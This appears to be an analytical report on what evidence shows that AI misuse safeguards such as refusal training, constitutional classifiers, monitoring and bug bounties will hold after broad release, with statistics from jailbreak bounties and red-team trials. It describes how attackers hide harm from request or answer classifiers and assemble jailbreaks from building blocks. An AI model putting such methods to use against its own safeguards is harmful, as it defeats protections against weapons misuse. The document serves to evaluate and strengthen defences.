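# What evidence should show that misuse safeguards will hold after broad release

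## How misuse safeguards work and why public release is a different test

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep their AI models on servers they control and let the public use them through apps and programming interfaces. Most people use the models for writing, coding or study. A few want help with something seriously harmful, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. Misuse safeguards are the measures that stop or deter those few: training the model to refuse, checking requests and answers with separate systems, reviewing account activity, and banning users.

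For a long time, developers could simply argue that their models knew too little about biology or hacking to matter. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call this an inability argument in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Once tests show that a model can give dangerous help, the argument fails and the case for release rests on the safeguards. OpenAI reached that point in cybersecurity with GPT-6 Astra. According to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it to the public two days after publishing that assessment. It is still unsettled what evidence would justify a broad release of this kind, whether to the general public or to any paying customer.

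All of this assumes that the developer runs the model. Someone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can run it without the outer layers.

### One request, several layers

Suppose a user with little training in biology wants help producing a dangerous pathogen. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical assistant with the defences they expect leading companies to use. How those defences handle such a user is a fair guide to how real systems would.

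After an identity check at sign-up, a safety classifier, which is a separate and usually smaller AI system, scores the user's request for harm. If the score is too high, the system rejects and logs the request, though some developers reroute it instead. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent requests that its classifiers flagged as cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). A request classifier works well on plain requests about topics its makers planned for, but poorly when the wording of a request doesn't show the harm. It does nothing about topics outside its coverage.

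If the request gets through, the model itself may refuse it, because the developer has trained it to. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large gain, but refusal training alone does not hold off someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, a user would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and the test set is not a sample of real attackers, so the true chance could be much higher or lower.

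When the model answers, another classifier can check the text as it is generated and stop it partway. The phrasing of the request matters less here, since the harmful content has to appear somewhere in the answer. But an answer can look harmless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on an earlier Anthropic system, some hiding the harm from the request check and others from the answer check. The paper's replacement system checks the answer together with the request. Red-teamers (people a developer engages to try to defeat its safeguards, so that it finds weaknesses before others do) then found serious weaknesses about half as often per query, though the counts were small, two against thirteen.

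A patient user can still spread a project over many conversations, none of them alarming. Monitoring, which means reviewing usage as it happens or afterward, is meant to catch this. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that run across many requests. Monitoring often detects misuse only after the model has answered, but if the project takes weeks or months, the developer can still prevent the harm by banning the account or reporting the user to the police. Because a banned user can open a new account, Clymer and colleagues pair bans with identity checks. OpenAI also uses a milder measure, having its model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that the company assesses as higher risk.

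The last layer is repair, in which developers collect methods that got through, add them to the training data for the model and the classifiers, and update both. Many also run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for each qualifying weakness they report. The hypothetical developer described by Clymer and colleagues updates its models every 24 hours and buys attack methods on black markets once the price falls to what a novice might pay. Developers can only fix weaknesses they know about, so a method that nobody reports and no classifier flags will keep working.

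The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls this stacking of measures defence in depth, and it works to the extent that the layers fail separately. Sometimes they do. After a researcher claimed publicly to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied, as SecurityWeek reported, that getting past the model's refusals leaves the separate classifiers running. But every layer has to make the same difficult distinction between harmful and legitimate requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research, and such a request is hard for the model, the classifiers and a human reviewer alike to identify. The layers' failures are therefore not independent, and multiplying their failure rates together would underestimate the chance that a harmful request gets past all of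 them.

### The cost of blocking harmless requests

A developer could tighten its classifiers until almost nothing harmful passed. Developers avoid this because it would also cause more false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks.

In a trial on real traffic, the newest system from Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of traffic without blocking any of it. Its predecessor flagged 0.38%. The example here uses these figures as stand-ins for false-positive rates, although they are shares of all traffic and some of the flagged requests may have been harmful. The other numbers are invented. Suppose a service receives 100 million harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones a day, and its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones.

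| | False-positive rate 0.05% | False-positive rate 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked per day | 50,000 | 380,000 |
| Harmful requests blocked per day | 950 | 950 |
| Share of blocked requests that are harmful | 1.9% | 0.25% |

Even at the lower rate, more than 98 of every 100 blocked requests come from people doing nothing wrong. The developer therefore cannot ban an account on a single flag, and it would need a very large staff to read every flagged conversation. Suppose that accepting the higher rate would also raise the share of harmful requests caught from 95% to 99%. The service would stop 40 more harmful requests a day and block 330,000 more harmless ones. Whether that is worth it depends on what those 40 requests could lead to. A developer might well accept it if they were for help with a pathogen, but probably not if they were for help with a crude scam email.

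Anthropic made roughly this choice with Fable 5. It launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, then loosened the classifier in August 2026, which cut biology-related rerouting by about 85% in Anthropic's own testing. Settings can also become stricter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new cyber classifier that blocked one reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging. A test result therefore applies to the settings in force on the day of the test, and those may change within weeks of release.

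### Jailbreaks and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of using a model that gets past its safeguards. Jailbreaks vary greatly in how much they unlock. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unlock only the probably harmless requests that the company blocks as a precaution, from narrow ones, which unlock a specific harmful behaviour. A universal jailbreak is a single method that unlocks harmful answers to nearly all requests in a domain, with little extra work for each new request.

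A jailbreak's breadth matters most when causing harm requires answers to many questions. A novice trying to make a weapon will get stuck repeatedly, on problems he could not have predicted. If every question needs its own jailbreak, he has to keep finding new ones, and each failed attempt gives the monitoring another chance to detect him. With a universal jailbreak, he only has to find one. Anthropic makes the same point about multi-step attacks in a July 2026 post on its cyber safeguards: a broader technique is more likely to cover all the steps. The reasoning is weaker for hacking, where a single working exploit for widely used software can do great damage. Testing only for universal jailbreaks is therefore appropriate in biology but covers perhaps half of what a developer should test for in cybersecurity.

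The word "universal" also has no fixed threshold. Cunningham and colleagues use it for a strategy that consistently works on a majority of the target questions in a domain. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests from the research organisation FAR.AI, requires a success rate above 75% in at least one domain. Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 uses a stricter definition, under which the user can interact with the model as if the safeguards were absent. A method that succeeds on six questions out of eight would meet the first definition, just miss the second and fall well short of the third. A report that testers found no universal jailbreak therefore means little unless readers know which definition the testers used.

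Jailbreaking a model may also make its answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on hard science questions, its accuracy fell from 74.2% in normal use to 32.3% under one attack method and 49% under another. This is somewhat reassuring, because an attacker with little expertise cannot easily tell which answers are wrong. But the gap between the two methods suggests to the researchers that attackers can find others that reduce accuracy less.

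### What release changes

Before release, a limited group of testers works for a limited time on one version of the system. Afterwards, anyone can attack it, with no deadline. Anthropic says the external bug bounty on Fable 5's cyber classifiers ran to over 1,000 hours and produced no universal jailbreak. If one in a million users of a hypothetical service with 100 million users spent ten hours a month attacking it, their attacks would total 1,000 hours every month. Most of those people would be less skilled than paid testers, but a pre-release test is still a small sample of the effort to come. Shah and colleagues suggest compensating for this by handicapping the defence, such as by telling the red team exactly how the safeguards work or by loosening the thresholds.

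Attackers also learn from each other. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from published papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers, and these combine into more than 100 million distinct attacks. Developers tend to patch the exact versions that circulate widely, but the underlying method often still works in a new form. People who read about an attack can therefore build a working version in far less time than it took to develop the original.

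The product also changes after release. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, counts new agent frameworks (software that lets a model carry out long tasks with tools) among the developments that can change what users get out of a model. One model may also reach customers through several platforms and access tiers, each with different safeguards. For this reason, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research group GovAI, recommends that developers report on every major configuration separately.

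Release also helps the defender, because the developer sees real attacks and can ban accounts and repair weaknesses while an attacker is still at work. Tests before release often leave this out. The GovAI report notes that current evaluations concentrate on model-level safeguards and do not fully cover access controls or monitoring, so they may understate the protection. It is hard to tell by how much, because a developer sees only what its systems flag or what someone reports. A jailbreak that fools every classifier can look like ordinary traffic in the logs, and a criminal who has one has good reason to keep it secret, so a month without known incidents after release is weak evidence that the safeguards are holding. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* accordingly asks developers to plan regular reassessment before they decide that their evidence is sufficient.

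### Known attacks, new attacks and acceptable risk

People who call a model safe to release tend to conflate three claims: that its safeguards resist known attacks, that they resist new ones, and that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Resistance to known attacks is the easiest to show. A developer can rerun jailbreaks from earlier rounds, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company did for Astra. Outsiders can run similar tests. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 expert-guided ones, and found none that was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Passing such a test is much less informative than failing it. Timm and colleagues say that a pass does not guarantee security, and they did not test attacks that adapt to the target's responses.

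New attacks can't be listed in advance, so the evidence that safeguards resist them is a search that found none, and its value depends on who searched, for how long and with what tools. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that no participant in the bounty programme on an intermediate version of their system found a single method that drew answers to all the target questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. Expert red-teamers working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the same version, with substantial effort and automated tools, so the bounty result held only for its participants. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the industry's own safety body, does not recommend any combination of safeguards, because measuring resilience to novel attacks is still a research problem.

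Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on who would attempt the harm, how much the model would help them, how many would give up when faced with hours or weeks of extra work, and how much expected harm is tolerable. No attack test measures these things. A safety case is one way to set out the argument that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI's conclusion that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" under its own framework is a judgement about all of these things, which a 91.5% refusal rate informs but cannot settle. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that red-teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

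Whether a safeguard can be broken does not by itself determine whether the risk is acceptable. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it was likely impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks completely, and aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to detect before anyone used them at scale. If it succeeds, the risk may be acceptable even though new attacks sometimes work. Conversely, a classifier that nobody manages to trick does not remove the danger if someone can carry out a harmful project using only questions the classifier allows.

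## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers trials: what a bug bounty can show

Anthropic has published detailed results from several searches for new attacks on its Constitutional Classifiers, a family of safety classifiers. In the first, a bug bounty, participants spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. In the second, a week-long public demonstration in February 2025, someone found one. These results are compatible, mainly because 3,000 hours of unsuccessful searching rules out much less than it seems to.

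### How the classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The developer first writes a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to block and what to allow. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, prohibit help with purifying restricted chemicals or scaling up their production, but allow explanations of school chemistry and lists of common medicines. A language model not trained to refuse then writes many requests and answers for each rule. The developer translates and rewords these examples, recasts them in the style of known jailbreaks, and adds harmless material from contractors, then trains classifiers on all of this data. To cover a new danger, the developer can edit the rules and generate new data without waiting to collect real examples of misuse.

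One classifier checks the request and another checks the answer. After every token (a word or part of a word), the answer classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer if that likelihood passes a threshold. In a separate check, 1.17% of jailbreak attempts produced harmful content before the classifier stopped the answer.

Training on examples of allowed content improved the classifiers' robustness by more than 40%, probably because a classifier that recognises harmless chemistry can apply a stricter threshold to everything else.

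### The automated tests

Sharma and colleagues tested a chemical-weapons version of the system on machine-generated jailbreaks, including kinds they had kept out of the training data. The classifiers cut the share of attempts that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals were 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers, a difference that could be due to chance.

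The burden on chemists is heavier than the average. In ordinary users' conversations about chemistry, the model itself refused 3.6% of requests and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. On a set of very hard chemistry exam questions, the classifiers wrongly flagged 26%.

The 4.4% figure is a share of the attacks that the researchers assembled. Real attackers will try a different mix and repeat whatever works, so even a rare success can become common. The researchers also found that no single transformation in the test got answers to all ten target questions, which is more relevant to the worst case. But that finding covers only the transformations they thought to include, so they also needed people to look for other attacks.

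### The first bounty

Anthropic ran the bounty through HackerOne, which manages such programmes. It invited 405 people, most of them from about 800 applicants, and counted 183 as active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Over two months, participants tried to find one method that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An automated grader passed an answer if it scored at least half as well on the relevant details as answers from a model without safeguards. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the participant's method got the model to answer. Participants received a description of the system's design. For most of the programme, they also learned which of their answers had passed and could resubmit once.

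Participants submitted 113 reports and earned $95,000 in total. No report passed on all ten questions, and nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report passed on more than five questions, and no participant passed on more than six even with all of their own reports combined.

The usual description of this result, "over 3,000 hours", is cautious. Sharma and colleagues estimate 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They based this on usage logs, calibrated against the hours that 69 participants reported, and warn that people may have overstated their time.

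Calling the result "no universal jailbreak" also took some judgement. One report seemed at first to have succeeded, but a programming error had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. The researchers excluded the report because the classifiers had worked. That is fair in a paper about classifiers, but someone deciding whether to release the system should count it, because an attacker can exploit a failure in any part of the system.

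The result also depends on the pass mark. If answering seven of the ten questions had been enough, nine methods would have passed. Sharma and colleagues reply that many high-scoring answers mentioned the right topics without giving usable instructions, and their printed examples support this. But a grader that gives such answers high scores is a poor measure of danger, and the researchers accept that it may also have missed some harmful answers. The choice of questions also had a large effect. Only four reports succeeded on the hardest question, while more than thirty succeeded on the easiest.

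The paper also tries to estimate how much the classifiers would hinder a novice. Its example is a process with 50 steps, all of which must succeed. Each step works 95% of the time with fully detailed help and 50% of the time with half the detail. The novice gets fully detailed help on 60% of steps and half-detailed help on the rest, which is roughly how the best participant did. The novice's chance of finishing is then about 100,000 times lower than with an unprotected model. The paper presents this as an illustration, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that one failed step ends the project. With the paper's numbers, the average step succeeds 77% of the time with the classifiers and 95% without. If the novice could retry each failed step once, with the same odds, the classifiers would reduce the chance of finishing by a factor of only about 13.

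### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a different version of the system, focused on chemical weapons. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions, arranged as levels. The company counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of effort. Anthropic offered no prize at first, but on 5 February it offered $10,000 to the first person to clear all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak.

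Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal. It judged another borderline because that method needed substantial changes for some questions and for parts of the answer to the last question. The other two participants got detailed answers to every question, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

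Conditions were in some ways easier than those a real attacker would face. Participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, but a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could have investigated persistent attackers and fixed weaknesses. Correcting the grader's faults and rerunning it would have changed only 0.26% of outcomes.

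The original bug bounty and the demonstration are easy to confuse, but they tested different systems. The original bounty had no accepted universal jailbreak. Anthropic's January 2026 description of a bug bounty "in which one universal jailbreak was found" is true only of the demonstration.

### What hours without a find rule out

Suppose that universal jailbreaks turn up at a constant average rate of *r* per hour of searching, each independently of the others. The chance of finding none in *N* hours is then e^(−*rN*). To get a 95% upper bound on the rate, find the value of *r* at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

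e^(−*rN*) = 0.05, so *r* = ln(20)/*N* ≈ 3/*N*.

With no finds in 3,000 hours, the upper bound on the rate is one find per 1,000 hours, so the expected number of finds in the next 3,700 hours is at most 3.7. That figure falls to 2.4 if the first bounty took 4,720 hours, and to 1.5 if it took as long as the top of the researchers' interval. The one universal jailbreak found in the demonstration is below all three figures. The two results would be unsurprising even if both trials had tested the same system. If the true rate were one find per 6,700 hours, the two trials' combined rate, the first 3,000 hours would pass without a find about 64% of the time.

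Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial. If none of *n* patients had the side effect, the upper bound on its probability is 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to methods, advises asking how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thorough their methods of detecting side effects were. In a bug bounty, thoroughness corresponds to the participants' skill and effort, which the number of hours does not measure.

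Bounties are far too short to show that universal jailbreaks are very rare. The hypothetical service in the previous section faced 1,000 hours of attacks a month. At the upper bound from the first bounty, that is one universal jailbreak a month. To lower the bound to one every ten years, a bounty would have to run for 360,000 hours without anyone finding a universal jailbreak, about 120 times as long as the first one. The 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak on Fable 5's cyber classifiers give a weaker bound, of up to three in the next 1,000 hours. Software engineers have long had the same problem. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) repeats a result from the 1980s that showing a failure rate of one in a billion takes about a billion tests.

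### Why the bound may be too optimistic

Even these modest bounds depend on assumptions that real bounties do not meet.

The formula counts an hour of a beginner's time the same as an expert's. Participants in the first bounty ranged from newcomers to professors and full-time bounty hunters. If only a tenth of the 3,000 hours came from people with a real chance of finding a universal jailbreak, the bound for people like them would be one find per 100 hours. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes similar calculations in drug safety, where specialists apply the rule to one age group or sex. In a bounty, though, nobody knows beforehand which participants are skilled.

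More hours from the same people will not fully solve this. In 35 HackerOne programmes, Maillart and colleagues found that each researcher could expect to discover only a limited number of bugs in any one programme. They take this as support for the theory that researchers have different skills and find bugs that others overlook. Broad release exposes the safeguards to many more people, one of whom may soon find a jailbreak that 183 participants missed. Hours of human testing are also limited evidence about automated attacks. The AI Security Institute later developed a fully automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers.

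Ordinary bug bounties tend to start fast and slow down. In the programmes that Maillart and colleagues studied, discoveries peaked within weeks of launch and then fell roughly in proportion to *t*^(−0.4), so the rate after ten weeks was about 40% of the rate after one week. This happens partly because researchers leave for newer programmes, so a quiet period late in a bounty may mean that people have lost interest.

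The demonstration followed the opposite pattern, with five days without a success and then four successes in the next two days. Finding a universal jailbreak probably takes one person many hours of cumulative work. If so, the hours per person matter as much as the total. Participants in the first bounty averaged about 26 hours each on the central estimate, or 16 if the total was 3,000 hours. In a later campaign against a reimplementation of the same design, the people who found universal jailbreaks reported spending 27 hours on average. Many participants in the first bounty may therefore have stopped too early. Thirty people working 100 hours each would have been a harder test than 183 people splitting the same 3,000 hours, at least if they were equally skilled.

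If most participants in a bug bounty start from the same published jailbreaks, their attempts are not independent, and the hundredth failure adds little evidence to the first ten. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use the example of a nuclear plant's safety system to show that assuming independent tests can make reliability estimates "extremely optimistic". Software with an unacceptable failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long series of related tests. In a bounty, if only one hour in ten went to new searching, 3,000 hours of work would give about as much evidence as 300 independent hours.

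*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) says that an assessor can learn little from a run without failures unless other evidence counts against the pessimistic explanations for it, and that a few failures can sometimes help. Likewise, if nobody finds a jailbreak, the safeguards may be strong or the testers weak, but a bounty with one hard-won success at least shows that its participants could find one. In this respect the demonstration is better evidence than the first bounty, though the first bounty's partial successes help a little by showing that its participants had some skill.

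A bug bounty needs an adequate reward to attract skilled researchers. The $95,000 that Anthropic paid in the first bounty comes to about $20 per estimated hour of work, and skilled security researchers can probably earn much more elsewhere. Google's experience is good evidence that rewards matter. In July 2024, it raised its maximum payment for bugs in its most sensitive products from $31,337 to $101,010. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the bugs reported before and after. Reports in that category rose by an average of three a month, and reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptional rose from 1.5 a month to 4.7. Two Google programmes that had not changed their rewards saw no significant increase.

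The number of newcomers each month barely changed. The extra high-value bugs came from experienced participants who turned to harder targets and from a small group of unusually productive newcomers. Wang and colleagues caution that outside events could explain part of the rise, and higher payments may affect the search for ordinary software bugs differently from the search for jailbreaks. Still, a bounty that pays too little is likely to lose the people whose failure to break the safeguards would have been informative, even if the number of participants stays the same. Anthropic's first bounty also gave people little reason to improve a working method, because an answer earned full payment once it had half the detail of the unprotected model's answer.

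The prototype in the first bounty refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service. That rate is too high for a commercial product, and refusing so much makes it much easier to block attacks. Sharma and colleagues then built better classifiers for the same range of weapons, which refused about 1.7%. These did even better on old attacks from the bounty, but participants never got to design new attacks against them. The 0.38-point increase in refusals that people often cite alongside the bounty comes from the narrower chemical-weapons system. The bounty's 3,000 hours of testing is therefore evidence about a robust but unusable prototype, not the usable system with the low refusal rate.

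Most of these problems make the bound too low, but the terms of access can make it too high. Participants had the grader's feedback and, in the demonstration, a target that did not change. They also had no reason to fear a ban or a police report. A criminal who faced all the layers of a live service might well need more time to find the same jailbreak. A bounty measures how hard one part of the defence is to break under conditions the developer sets, and there is no fixed way to convert that into the difficulty of a real attack.

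### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues made the system check the answer together with the request, and they added a first stage, a probe that reads the model's internal activity while it writes. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the two scores together decide whether to block. The probe needs almost no extra compute because it reuses calculations the model has already made. Anthropic estimates that the complete system adds only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. Layered defences need layers that make different mistakes, and the mistakes of the probe and the separate classifier overlap less than those of two separate classifiers do.

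The researchers ran bounties on the old design and on three versions of the new one. They called a method a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail the unprotected model gave.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
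| Request and answer checked together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

Participants spent about 1,736 hours testing the final system, and the single high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. Anthropic reports that refusals fell 87% compared with the original classifiers, but this compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38-point increase in the 2025 paper, which was measured under different rules and settings. Compared with the rebuilt version of the old design, refusals fell by about a third.

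The final system has the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities per query and may well be the strongest of the four, but the evidence for this is weak. If it were no better than the old design, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence from universal jailbreaks is weaker still, since a system as vulnerable as the old one would go that many queries without a universal jailbreak about one time in three. By the 3/*N* rule, 1,736 hours without one are consistent with up to six in the next 3,700 hours.

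Cunningham and colleagues also changed the terms of the bounty during the trials. For the two-stage and final systems, they raised the top reward to $35,000, shifted money from partial successes to universal ones, and paid extra for more detailed answers. They gave participants access that did not use up credits, and practice questions with the grading criteria, which improved the quality of submissions. They also replaced four of the eight target questions. Better rewards and access should have produced more finds, so the low numbers for the later systems are somewhat more impressive than they look, although the new questions could have raised or lowered those numbers.

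The successful jailbreaks also give some idea of how much time, money or skill an attacker needs to get past the safeguards. The four universal jailbreaks against the old design took an average of 27 hours each, and the one against the next version took 100. The second figure rests on a single case, and both leave out everyone who worked for a long time and found nothing, so they understate the typical effort. A developer can still compare these figures with the time a particular kind of attacker would be willing to spend, which it cannot do with a report that nobody succeeded.

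Experts outside the bounty broke the two-stage system, even though its bounty covered almost three times as many queries as the final system's. This is a warning about relying on such a report. The two systems' rates of high-risk vulnerabilities are also too close, given the small counts, to show that the same experts would fail against the final system.

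## How Anthropic and OpenAI justified releases behind biological safeguards

A bounty measures how well safeguards hold up, but the developer still has to decide whether the result is good enough to release the model. Anthropic made that decision for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI made it two months later for ChatGPT agent, which browses the web, runs code and carries out long tasks. By then, neither company could show that its model knew too little biology to be dangerous, so each argued that its safeguards were strong enough.

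Anthropic and OpenAI applied these safeguards without having shown that their models were dangerous. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 clearly outperformed its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not yet determined whether the model needed stronger protection, but could not rule it out, so it applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections as a precaution. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives similar reasoning. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the agent as having "High" biological capability because its previous models had come close to that threshold. Seven experts who tried a version trained not to refuse found that it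 still made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months, and thought that the real threat was a resourceful novice who persisted.

### The expected attacker

Both companies planned mainly for misuse by someone with little expertise who consults the model repeatedly over weeks or months. Anthropic expects such a person to need dozens of queries. OpenAI also planned for misuse by experts who want to modify a known pathogen. It worked with outside specialists to map the steps someone might take to acquire or modify a respiratory virus, and marked steps as critical if an attacker cannot skip them and AI would help most with them.

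Because such an attacker needs answers to many questions, both companies concentrated on universal jailbreaks. Anthropic admits in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that this picture could be wrong, since a novice might use the model briefly to draw up a good plan and then spend months carrying it out alone. Anthropic has no confident view on how likely that is, and provisionally leaves such cases out of its main analysis. It also accepts that it offers less protection against routes to a weapon that it did not focus on. If a good plan is most of what a novice lacks, the rest of Anthropic's argument is much weaker.

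### What counted as enough

Anthropic's policy requires an ASL-3 model to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its dangerous capabilities. The company decided that it could not quantify this requirement, because nobody has reliable statistics on how often AI would help someone build a weapon. It chose a qualitative standard instead, identifying the most likely paths to harm and putting "significant obstacles" in them. It rejected stricter readings that would require it to guard against every path or stop every attempt. The policy also requires monitoring and rapid repair, which would have little purpose if safeguards never failed.

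That is a fair argument against demanding perfection. But "significant obstacles" seems a weaker standard than another in the same policy, which asks for red-teaming that shows realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to consistently get seriously useful information. An obstacle could be significant even if one attacker in ten overcomes it. Anthropic cites its red-teaming results under this second requirement but doesn't specify what counts as "highly unlikely".

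OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and an internal advisory group decided that they did. To support this decision, OpenAI claims that users cannot cause severe harm by the routes in its threat model, and that if a safeguard fails, the company will detect the misuse and respond in time. No test could prove the first claim as worded. OpenAI accepts that someone may discover a universal jailbreak after launch, so much of the argument depends on detection and response.

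### The evidence for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's most detailed evidence from human testers came from tests of earlier classifiers. In its February 2025 public demonstration, the four people who answered all eight questions each spent at least an estimated 33 hours, and 50 on average. The last question took at least three hours, even for people who had already answered the other seven. Their answers scored a total of 38.7 points on the grading criteria, compared with 56 for a model without safeguards. But participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, so they might have scored higher with the same methods.

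Anthropic gives several reasons why these results may not apply to the launched system. The classifiers guarding Opus 4 are smaller than the tested ones, and the company set them to block fewer harmless requests. Real attackers may ask questions that are easier to get answered than the test questions. Jailbreakers will also adapt as they get used to this kind of defence.

Most of the published results for the new classifiers come from automated tests, in which the classifiers did well against known attacks. They blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 attempts that applied jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions. They also blocked 98.3% of successful attacks saved from an earlier bounty, compared with 93.1% for the classifiers that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming.

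People also attacked the new classifiers, in a pre-launch bounty that used the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 and in other red-teaming. This is the human testing closest to the launched system. Testers found "several" methods of extracting dangerous information. Most produced much worse answers than an unprotected model would give, though "this has varied". Anthropic says it identified effective fixes for all the methods, but it does not say how many people took part, how long they spent or how the fixed system did when they attacked it again.

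Anthropic also ran a small trial to see how much a working jailbreak would help a novice. It gave 24 people with scientific training but no biology experience up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had internet search only, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had the safeguarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, while the group with the unprotected model did significantly better than both. With only eight people per group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from the jailbreak. It also tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warns against assuming that all other jailbreaks would reduce the model's abilities as much.

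The company's conclusion includes one number, an estimate that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak will be available on at most one day in every five to ten. The company gives no calculation for this estimate, which is less reassuring than it sounds. At that rate, an attacker would have 9 to 18 days of access over a 90-day project. He could ask dozens of questions in an afternoon, so the days without access would hinder him only if he had problems that could not wait until a jailbreak worked again. For the estimate to hold, if each repair took five days, new public jailbreaks could appear no more than once every 25 to 50 days.

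Anthropic thinks an attacker is unlikely to find or buy a jailbreak that stays private for long, because bounty hunters and people who post jailbreaks online would probably find it too. This assumes that different people tend to find the same jailbreaks, and the HackerOne study by Maillart and colleagues gives reason to doubt that assumption.

### The evidence for ChatGPT agent

OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all requests for help with biological weapons, and to withhold detailed practical help on biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. A fast classifier scans all the agent's traffic for biology-related content, and a second, reasoning model determines whether the user may see that content. Automated systems and human reviewers look for accounts to ban.

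The company tested these layers separately and published a success rate for each. On prompts from expert red-teamers, the trained model alone responded safely 87.9% of the time. The first classifier caught 96% of biology content. The second model caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a deliberately hard test set, which included jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version. These figures come from different test sets, so they cannot be combined into a failure rate for the whole system.

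Sixteen red-teamers with relevant doctorates then attacked an early version of the complete system. They made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. Before launch, OpenAI either patched the weakness behind each of those 16 submissions or decided on review that the content was allowed. It does not say how many it patched, which matters because only a patch makes the system safer.

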